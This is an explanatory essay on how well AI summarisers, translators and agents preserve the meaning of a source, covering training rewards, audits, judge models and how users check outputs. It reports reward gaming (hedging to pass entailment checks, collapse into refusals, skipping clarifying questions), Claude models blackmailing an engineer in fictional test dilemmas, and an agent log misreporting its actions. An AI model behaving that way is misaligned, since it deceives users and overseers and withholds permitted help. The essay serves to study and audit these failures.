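A model can satisfy an entailment reward by hedging everything, because a strong claim implies a weaker one. If the clinic writes "Do not stop either medicine", a checker may well accept "It may be best not to stop either medicine". So the reward can discourage a model from turning "may" into "does" but do little to stop it from turning "does" into "may", and Elena could read a firm warning as a suggestion. Checking entailment in both directions would catch this, since the weaker sentence doesn't imply the stronger one.

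Refusing to answer is the extreme case. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which beats declining only if *p* is above 2/3. Before this training, the Llama model was right about 18% of the time when it answered a set of hard factual questions, so the reward favors declining nearly all of them. Amatya and colleagues found that training did collapse into refusals at the published learning rate, or when they skipped an initial round of fine-tuning.

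On their shared tests, none of the five methods substantially improved on the untrained model. Each method was trained only once, on a small model, so this doesn't rule out larger gains elsewhere. The methods aim at truth about the world rather than fidelity to a source. Fidelity is easier to check in a summary, because the checker has the source text.

### Rewards for translation

A text has no single correct translation, so most reinforcement learning for translation relies on learned metrics, which are models trained to predict human quality scores. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) combines a learned metric's score with a simple check that the output has the right format.

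The model can then learn to make errors that the metric misses, which may explain why the WMT25 system ranked first by automatic metrics in Egyptian Arabic did so badly with human raters. *RIVAL* (2025) and *Mending the Holes* (2026) both try to reduce this problem. WALAR, the method in *Mending the Holes*, improved one small model's score for translation out of English from −8.98 to −6.76, where zero is best. That looks like progress, but those scores also came from a learned metric, so human raters would have to confirm it.

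Back-translation gives a reward without a learned metric. A second model translates the output back into the source language, and the reward depends on how closely the result matches the original. This can catch a lost negation, because "Take it with milk" doesn't match "Do not take it with milk". But it favors literal translation. *Está fuera del bosque* may well come back as "You're out of the woods", although a Spanish reader would think of trees. It also can't detect the wrong gender in *Estoy preocupado*, since "I'm worried" comes back either way. A model that leaves the text in English gets a perfect match, so the developer must check the output language separately.

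### Training models to ask

If the source or the instruction is unclear, a model that has to produce an answer can only guess, and ordinary training seldom rewards it for asking. Training a model to ask requires a user who can answer thousands of questions, so developers usually have another model simulate the user.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives GPT-4o the true request and lets the model in training ask GPT-4o up to three questions. The reward depends on the final answer and on how much information each question yields, so a question that changes nothing earns no bonus. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains against both patient and impatient simulated users, which penalizes interruptions. According to *SpeakRL* (2025), rewards for when and what to ask improved task success and shortened conversations, presumably because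 the model spent less time on wrong guesses.

These rewards can fail too. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained models to work out which object a user meant, sometimes by asking two or three questions. In one run with GRPO, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed more, but its average reward was still 0.881. A guess between two remaining objects is often right, so the model could earn most of the reward without asking which one the user meant. With supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model asked the right number of questions in 89.1% of the conversations that needed two and 66.7% of those that needed three.

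A simulated user also has definite preferences and answers at once. Elena may not know which cuff size fits her arm, and she may be in an exam and unable to reply. Training with simulated users teaches a model to elicit preferences the user already has, but may not teach it to explain a choice the user hasn't thought about.

### Training the summarizer for long tasks

*CompactionRL* (2026) trains an agent on long tasks with compaction, in which the agent summarizes its own history. The training covers both its actions and its summaries.

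The quality of the summaries affects how well the agent performs. When the researchers changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the best summarizer raised the agent's score on a set of programming tasks from 49.0% to 55.5%.

The usual reward is success on the whole task, but *RECAP* (2026) points out that this gives only indirect feedback on each summary. A task can fail a hundred steps after a good summary or succeed despite a bad one, so *RECAP* adds a signal that evaluates each summary directly.

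Side constraints are another difficulty, because an agent can break one and still finish the task. A reward for finishing could even favor a summarizer that drops Elena's instruction to wait for her approval. Developers could instead score each summary on whether it keeps every standing instruction, or end the task with a score of zero when the agent breaks one. The 6.5-point gain in *CompactionRL* doesn't show whether the summaries kept any standing instructions. *MaxIM* (2026) trains models to update a summary as a conversation grows. It at least has judges compare truthfulness and usefulness separately, and it counts invented constraints against a summary.

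### Whether fidelity carries over to other tasks

A developer can't train a model on every kind of letter, instruction and web page, so it matters whether a model that learns to keep hedges in summaries will also keep them in translations. Most of the relevant evidence comes from alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well in general.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from doing things like blackmailing an engineer in fictional dilemmas. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the behavior, the misbehavior rate fell to about 3%.

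They then trained the model on quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Separately, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In these experiments, training that included reasons and variety carried over to new situations much better than training on examples close to the test.

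Other results are less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training one model on documents about misaligned AIs affected its behavior only in similar settings, and that the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. Documents about aligned AIs also made little difference on realistic tests. But *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on which documents about their intended behavior they were trained on first. Whether such training transfers probably depends on details of the data and the model that nobody fully understands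 yet.

None of these alignment studies measured whether a model preserved the meaning of a text. Researchers could reasonably try the same approach for that, for example by training a model both to keep "may" in a drug warning and to explain why it matters. But good values don't guarantee fidelity and can work against it. When Zahraei and colleagues tested models with a plain request for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and AlShikh found that Claude Opus 5.5 often altered lawful business instructions.

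There is little direct evidence about whether fidelity learned on one task transfers to others. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models to answer a question about each document, or to label whether it supported a claim, the gap on safety topics remained, at about 31 and 33 points for the open models. So the problem isn't limited to summaries, but they did not test whether their repaired preference data helped with these other formats, nor did they test translation or agents. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) comes closer to the right design because it trains models on synthetic tasks and scores them on others, such as summarizing and simplifying text, though those two tasks are much alike.

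To test properly whether this training transfers to other tasks, researchers would train a model to preserve commitments in one task, such as summarizing medical letters, and then measure how often it drops hedges when translating, changes claims when rewriting, and forgets side constraints after compaction. These errors may have different causes, so the results could well differ from task to task. Until then, a developer who has trained a model to summarize faithfully should not assume that it also translates faithfully.

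## Auditing fidelity and helping users check it

A model that learned to summarize faithfully in training may still drop a hedge when it translates Elena's mail, so its developer has to measure what it does in use. An audit of an AI intermediary can follow these steps:

1. Decide which commitments matter and what counts as an error.
2. Sample real traffic, with extra samples where mistakes are dangerous.
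3. Compare each output with its source.
4. Test the checker on errors that the auditors already know about.
5. Estimate the true error rate and its margin of uncertainty.
6. Repeat the audit whenever the model or its instructions change.

### Choosing the errors and the samples

Auditors should list the source's commitments before they see the output, because a fluent summary can make what it leaves out seem unimportant. Lists of common failures are a useful start. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published by the EBU and the BBC, includes categories such as altered quotes, missing viewpoints and wrong scope. In one of its examples, ChatGPT reported only seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe", but the figure was for the UK alone. A checker that only looked for the number seven in the source would have accepted this. Auditors also have to rate each error by the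 harm it could do, because the severity weights common in translation scoring can count five clumsy phrases as equal to one reversed dosage instruction.

A purely random sample contains few of the most dangerous cases. If 2% of a service's outputs concern medicine, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. The auditors can instead take 300 medical outputs and 300 others, and then weight the results by each group's share of the traffic:

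Overall error rate = Σ (group's share of traffic × group's error rate)

If 5% of the medical outputs and 1% of the others contain a serious error, the overall rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.1%. Auditors who pooled the two samples without weighting them would report 3%. Auditors should also publish the medical rate separately, because readers can't see it in the overall rate.

The audit sample has to include messages the assistant hid and actions it took, as well as texts it wrote. Real mail is private, so auditors need users' permission, and people who agree to share their mail may receive different kinds of mail from those who refuse.

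### Five ways to compare source and output

Elena's faulty summary said that her antibiotic "interacts" with her tablets, that she may need a different one, and that she should call by Friday so a nurse can check her dose. The table shows how five methods would handle this summary.

| Method | Result for Elena's summary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation: a reader checks each commitment | Should find the lost "may", the invented "different one" and the missing advice not to stop either medicine | Slow, and readers overlook errors in mostly good summaries |
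| Entailment check: a model judges whether the email implies each sentence | Should reject the first two sentences | Doesn't detect omissions |
| Question answering: a model answers questions from the summary alone | Finds no answer to "May Elena stop her tablets before she calls?" | Covers only what the questions ask |
| Judge model: a language model compares the two texts | Depends on the model and its instructions | Often accepts small changes in strength |
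| Decision test: some people read the email and others the summary | Shows whether more readers of the summary would stop their tablets | Needs many people, and misses errors that don't affect the decision |

Human annotation is the usual standard for judging the other methods, but it can miss errors. *Averaging Bias* re-examined four collections of summaries that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful as a whole, using five judge models to check every sentence. In one collection, all five models found an error in 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful. In the other three, the figure was 2% to 14%. A human annotator reviewed some of the sentences that all five models had flagged and judged 50% to 89% of them unfaithful, depending on the collection. The original annotators seem to have accepted summaries that were mostly right.

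People judge fidelity better when the question is narrower. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three people compare pairs of sentences and decide whether one claimed more than the evidence allowed. When an edit was meant to make a claim broader or stronger, any two of them agreed about 89% of the time. So auditors should ask readers about one commitment at a time, even though this takes longer than asking for an overall verdict.

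Entailment checks take little effort to run, but their scores are a poor guide to whether any one summary is faithful. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared them with human ratings of 51 clinical trial summaries and found a correlation of only 0.30. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, which an entailment check might be expected to catch. These scores can also change when the meaning doesn't. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o reword summaries in seven ways that kept their meaning, for example by using synonyms. All six metrics they tested, two of them based purely on entailment, gave different scores to some of the reworded versions. One metric, UniEval, consistently handled double negatives badly, so it might score "not unsafe" differently from "safe".

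Question answering is better suited to finding omissions. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) presents a method for sign language translation in which a model writes multiple-choice questions from a correct translation, then tries to answer them from the translation being tested. The method discards questions that have more than one right answer or that the model can answer without reading anything. Short subtitles yielded about three questions each, and longer sentences about eleven.

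The filter against guessing makes the score more meaningful, but it could remove the question that matters most to Elena. Patients generally shouldn't stop their medicine without asking, so a model may answer correctly from background knowledge even though the summary doesn't mention this. Auditors could keep the question and require the model to quote the sentence that supports its answer.

Decision tests come closest to measuring harm. The experiment on company filings, in which about 31% of decisions flipped, used models as the readers. A test with people needs separate groups for the original and the summary, because nobody can forget the original after reading it. Suppose 90% of people who read the clinic's email would keep taking their tablets, compared with 80% of those who read the summary. The test would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.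 Testing on this scale is practical for a few common kinds of medical message, but not for every output.

Judge models are popular because they can read everything. *Averaging Bias* compared five open models with a human annotator on 492 sentences. The best model, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%. These rates are tolerable for comparing two systems over thousands of summaries, but they are much higher than the error rate the operator of a good service would hope to measure.

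### Testing the checker with planted edits

In a planted-edit test, auditors insert a known change of meaning and see whether the checker catches it. They also need to insert harmless changes, because a checker that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

Chen and colleagues ran such a test on seven mostly small judge models. They used 246 edits that people had confirmed made a claim broader or stronger, and 96 that changed only a claim's style, word order or format. They set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict for at least 90% of the harmless edits. At those settings, the judges changed their verdicts for an average of only 32% of the edits that broadened or strengthened a claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout reached 9%.

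The judges responded least often to lost hedges, reacting to only 21% of edits that removed one, compared with 38% of those that removed a condition and 45% of those that strengthened a quantifier. Some judges may have noticed a change but thought it too small to affect the verdict. That would make little difference to Elena, since the summary would still pass.

High agreement with published labels doesn't rule out this problem. Chen and colleagues found that a program that saw only surface features, such as length and punctuation, matched 55% to 67% of the labels in public test sets where random guessing would match half. A judge can therefore do fairly well on such a set without understanding the claims.

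Kaliutau tested what happens when the text around an error also changes, as it does in most real rewrites. The test used 80 passages, each with one planted edit. Forty edits changed modality (how possible or certain something is), 29 changed a frequency or quantity, and 11 changed precision. Gemma 4 31B then reworded the rest of each passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four models judged whether each version preserved the original meaning. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the altered versions.

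| Judge model | Only the planted edit | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

Among passages for which a judge gave usable answers in both conditions, rewording raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. The checklist reduced false approvals by 24 to 76 points. It told the judge to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and to reject any change in certainty even if the gist was the same.

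In one passage, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this when it was the only change, but approved the reworded version, describing the edit as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". It had detected the difference but didn't treat it as a reason to reject the text until it was given the checklist. This suggests that part of the problem is a vague standard, which is much easier to fix than an inability to detect the change.

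The test has important limits. One model did all the rewriting and was also one of the judges. Of 24 rewrites reviewed, 20 might contain other changes of meaning, so the checklist may sometimes have caught those instead of the planted edit. The passages were also chosen to be clear test cases, so the rates don't show how often a real editor's errors would go undetected.

The most serious gap is that the test included no valid full paraphrases, so it can't show how many good rewrites the checklist would reject. The only harmless change was an added heading, and even then GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages with the checklist, compared with 4 of 78 without it. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) shows how common such rejections can be. It required both judges to approve each of 529 edited reviews. This rule rejected 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the edits that people considered correct.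 Some of those rejections were for poor fluency or other changes that the human labels didn't cover, so not all were mistakes. Still, a service that used such a strict rule would have to redo or review about half of its good work.

### Turning test results into an error rate

Suppose that auditors check 300 random outputs and find no failures. The true rate could still be about 1%. If each output has a probability *p* of being bad, the chance of finding no bad outputs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

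(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

If auditors check 300 outputs and find no failures, they can't rule out a failure rate of 1% with the usual 95% confidence. At 50,000 outputs a day, that rate would mean 500 bad outputs, though the true number may well be lower. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so the auditors would need about 3,000 clean samples to bring it down to 0.1%, or 50 a day. This calculation assumes that they recognize every failure. If they catch only 80%, the limit after 300 clean samples rises to 1.25%, or 625 a day.

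An automatic checker can examine all 50,000 outputs, but the share that it flags is not the error rate. Let *a* be the share of bad outputs that it catches, *b* the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, and *e* the true error rate. The flag rate is then

*f* = *a* × *e* + *b* × (1 − *e*)

and solving for *e* gives

*e* = (*f* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

If the checker catches 80% of bad outputs, wrongly flags 5% of good ones and flags 8% of all outputs, the true error rate is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Of the day's 50,000 outputs, 2,000 are bad. The checker flags 1,600 of these and misses 400, and it also flags 2,400 good ones. Most of its flags are false alarms, even though it classifies 94% of all outputs correctly.

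Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend measuring *a* and *b* on human-labeled examples and including the uncertainty of both in the result. This uncertainty matters a great deal when errors are rare. If the auditors measured *b* as 5% on 500 good outputs, its true value could easily be between 3% and 7%. The same 8% flag rate would then imply an error rate between about 1.4% and 6.5%, or 700 to 3,200 bad outputs a day.

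The choice of planted errors can matter even more. DeepSeek caught 84% of Kaliutau's edits when nothing else in the passage changed, but only 22% when the surrounding text was reworded. With *b* at 5% and a flag rate of 8%, about 4% of outputs are bad if the detection rate is 84%, and about 18% if it is 22%. Auditors of a rewriting tool would therefore badly underestimate its share of bad outputs if they planted errors in otherwise unchanged text.

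The correction also works poorly with a weak checker, because it divides by *a* − *b*, which is then small. With the figures in the example, an error of one point in the flag rate changes the estimate by 1.3 points. If the checker caught only 32% of errors, the same one-point error would change the estimate by almost four points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can then make bias worse, especially if auditors measure the checker on one model's outputs and reuse the figures for another's. A new model may make subtler errors than the old one, so auditors should measure the checker again after every major update.

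### An audit of the clinic's messages

Suppose the developer of Elena's assistant wants to know how well it handles emails from clinics. The developer gets permission to use 300 of them. A nurse and a translator list the commitments in each email and mark those whose loss could cause harm. In Elena's email, they mark the advice not to stop either medicine, the Friday deadline, and the instruction to call the same day if she feels faint.

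The reviewers then compare each of the assistant's outputs (the translation, the summary, the email's place in the inbox and the drafted reply) with the original email, because a summary can match a faulty translation. If the translation is correct but the summary lacks the advice about stopping, they know to fix the summarizing step. They also check the action record to see whether the assistant sent the reply before Elena approved it.

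Auditors test the automatic checker by adding errors to correct summaries. They remove "not", change Friday to Monday, or turn "may, in some patients, interact" into "interacts". They make these changes both in the original wording and in reworded versions. They also mix in correct paraphrases, such as "phone us" instead of "call us", to measure how often the checker flags correct text as wrong.

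Suppose the reviewers find a dangerous error in 12 of the 300 summaries. That is 4%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 7%. The developer changes the prompt so that warnings come first, and runs the new version on the same emails. If six of the errors disappear and no new ones appear, the improvement is probably real, since a result this one-sided would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A fall from 12 errors to 6 in a fresh sample of 300 would be much weaker evidence, because the new emails might be easier.

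The developer still needs some emails that it didn't use while adjusting the prompt. Otherwise it may end up with an assistant that handles those 300 emails well and others no better than before.

### What outsiders can test

Researchers and journalists usually can't see a company's prompts, logs or model, but they can often control the input and see the output. The EBU and its partners did this by putting the same 30 questions to four closed news assistants. AI Forensics had Apple's on-device model summarize invented stories that differed only in the character's ethnicity. Such paired inputs are especially useful because outsiders can see, without knowing how the system works, that it treats two nearly identical messages differently.

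The same approach could work for inbox filters. Researchers could open test accounts, send them the clinic's email among newsletters, and count how often the assistant hides it. They could then change only the sender's address, the language or the position of the deadline. But the test accounts would lack Elena's history with her clinic, and a filter that relies on past mail might treat a real user's messages differently.

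Planted inputs also can't show how common a problem is in real use, so outsiders need data from users to measure that. The Pew Research Center has shown that collecting such data is possible on a fairly large scale, by recording a month of web browsing by 900 adults who agreed to it. A similar panel could donate pairs of emails and summaries, but the volunteers would have to consent, and researchers would have to take great care with private messages from the people who wrote to them.

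Outsiders have the most trouble finding the causes of failures. The audit of Grok's explanations could trace a political slant to one phrase in Grok's instructions only because X had published them. Without an agent's logs, outsiders also can't tell whether the agent read a user's instruction and ignored it or lost the instruction when summarizing its history. A company can change its model without announcing it, so outsiders should record the date of every test and regularly rerun a fixed set of inputs.

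Companies could make outside checks much more useful, without revealing their prompts, by publishing the size of their audit samples, the share of planted errors their checkers catch, the share of good outputs the checkers wrongly flag, and the date of each model change. A claim of "99% accuracy" is hard to interpret without this information.

### How often people check

Many AI services rely on users to catch the remaining errors and provide links for checking, but few users follow the links. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the Pew panel's browsing in March 2025. About 18% of the panel's searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above the results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to those pages.

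| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the length and type of question and for individual habits. The data are observational, so they can't prove that the summaries caused people to stop reading. The researchers collected the result pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. But the 1% figure is so low that such differences are unlikely to change the conclusion.

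Not clicking on references is often reasonable, since someone who wants to know when a film came out has little to lose from a wrong answer. But people rarely check even when checking is the task, which is more worrying. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references on every system. They used ChatGPT's references most, and clicked on about 12% of them. Most systems still received satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but people who haven't been asked to check would probably check even less.

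There is less evidence that search summaries help people make better decisions. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people searched for social science literature with and without AI summaries. They rarely expanded the summaries, and they clicked on slightly fewer results when summaries were available. They were also slightly more confident in their decisions with summaries, but that difference could be due to chance.

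### Links and quoted passages

A citation can raise trust even if nobody opens it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but trusted answers with five no more than answers with one. They also trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. But a citation to a relevant-looking page that doesn't support the claim would be much harder to spot than a random one.

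Quoted passages make AI answers easier to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge AI answers about science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Some people were given the whole article, some the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and others an AI explanation of why the answer was right. People with the paragraphs were faster than those with the whole article and about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more wrong answers.

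The comparison was somewhat unfair to AI explanations, because the researchers told the model to justify each answer. A model told to look for errors might do less damage. Even so, the result is a good reason not to let an assistant defend its own summary. The paragraphs also have a weakness, because the software chose them for similarity to the answer. If Elena's summary mentions only the phone call, the software may show her the sentence about the call and leave out the one about stopping her tablets. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may need the full source for more complex checks.

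In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that matched each claim in a language model's answer with evidence from scientific papers lowered people's trust in the model but did not significantly change their reliance on its answers. Some participants edited very little because they were short of time, which is also a common reason for using an assistant.

### Checking a translation without knowing the language

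The receptionist at Elena's clinic may want to send her a machine translation but be unable to read Spanish. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbor. Half of the 20 translations were safe. Each person decided first without help and then with one of four aids.

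| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from the original and from the translation | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.22 |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.06 |
| AI explanation of the translation's quality | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.11 |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.89 |

The two aids that let people compare meanings themselves worked best. For example, the question table might list "May I stop the tablets?" with the answer "no" from the original and "yes" from the translation, so the receptionist could see at once that something was wrong. People trusted AI explanations more than back-translation, but the explanations more often led them to change their minds wrongly. Highlights did not significantly improve decisions, probably because they mark words in a language the reader doesn't know.

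Even with the best aid, people were wrong almost a quarter of the time, and they were generally better at confirming good translations than at spotting bad ones. The translation errors were also artificial. Back-translation, which translates a message back into its original language, can hide an error if the second translation happens to correct it. A receptionist could reasonably use these aids to decide which messages need a translator urgently, but not to approve dosage instructions without one.

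Elena has the opposite problem, because she can read the translation but not the original. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation would not help someone in her position. A question table in Spanish might help, although they didn't test that.

### Marked changes and lists of withheld items

When an assistant polishes Elena's own message, it can mark what it changed. The poor results for highlighted errors matter little here, since she can read both versions. But a tool that marks every changed word will highlight most of a thorough rewrite, and she may stop looking. It would be more useful to mark only changes that affect a commitment, such as dropping "may" from "I think you may have given me the wrong tablets". Kaliutau similarly suggests keeping the original phrase next to the edited sentence when precision matters. But the software would have to detect changes in commitment,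 and judge models are often bad at that, so an unmarked sentence could seem safer than it is.

The aids for checking text don't help with an email that Elena never sees. An inbox assistant could list what it withheld, with the sender, the subject and a short reason. A list of 188 hidden messages a day would be as much work to read as the inbox itself, so the assistant should put the doubtful ones first and group the newsletters together. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether people read such lists. The lists are still worth providing, because a person who misses an appointment can at least find out what happened.

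### Action logs

Agents often provide a log of what they did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that could operate a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the participants could read every step and look at screenshots. In a pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant believed the log.

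The participants found the logs long and repetitive. *HANSEL* (2026) explains that full logs mix important steps with failed clicks and abandoned searches, so users can't tell where to look. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 software developers described spot-checking their agents' work instead of reviewing it fully.

Shorter summaries of the process can hide errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three alternatives with another 12 people. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, because they accepted wrong answers when the general approach looked reasonable. A list of the task's requirements, with how the agent had interpreted each one, worked best.

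They then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. In a third study, again with 12 people, it helped participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their overall accuracy, though a study this small could have missed a modest gain. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who used the old display were. A developer who measured only speed and user confidence would have considered the new design a clear success.

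For a purchase, a short report could therefore list each of Elena's requirements next to evidence from outside the agent, such as the shop's own page with the cuff size and price. It should also list what the agent looked for and didn't find. The full log should remain available for disputes, but few users will catch an error by reading it.

### What Elena can check herself

Elena can't check everything, so she should focus on checking before she does anything that would be hard to undo, such as stopping a medicine, paying a bill or ignoring a deadline. For the clinic's email, she can start by comparing the numbers, names and dates in the translation with the original, which doesn't require much English. She can then ask the assistant a narrow question, such as whether the email tells her to stop or continue her tablets, and have it show her the exact sentence. She can check that sentence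 with a second translation tool. If the two translations disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because both make the same mistake.

Elena's best check is to ask the clinic, because it knows what it meant. She could write, "I understand that I should keep taking both medicines until I speak to you on Friday. Is that right?" The nurse can then correct any mistake, even if neither of them knows where it occurred. Here, the mistake is "on Friday". The email asks Elena to call by Friday, so she can phone today.
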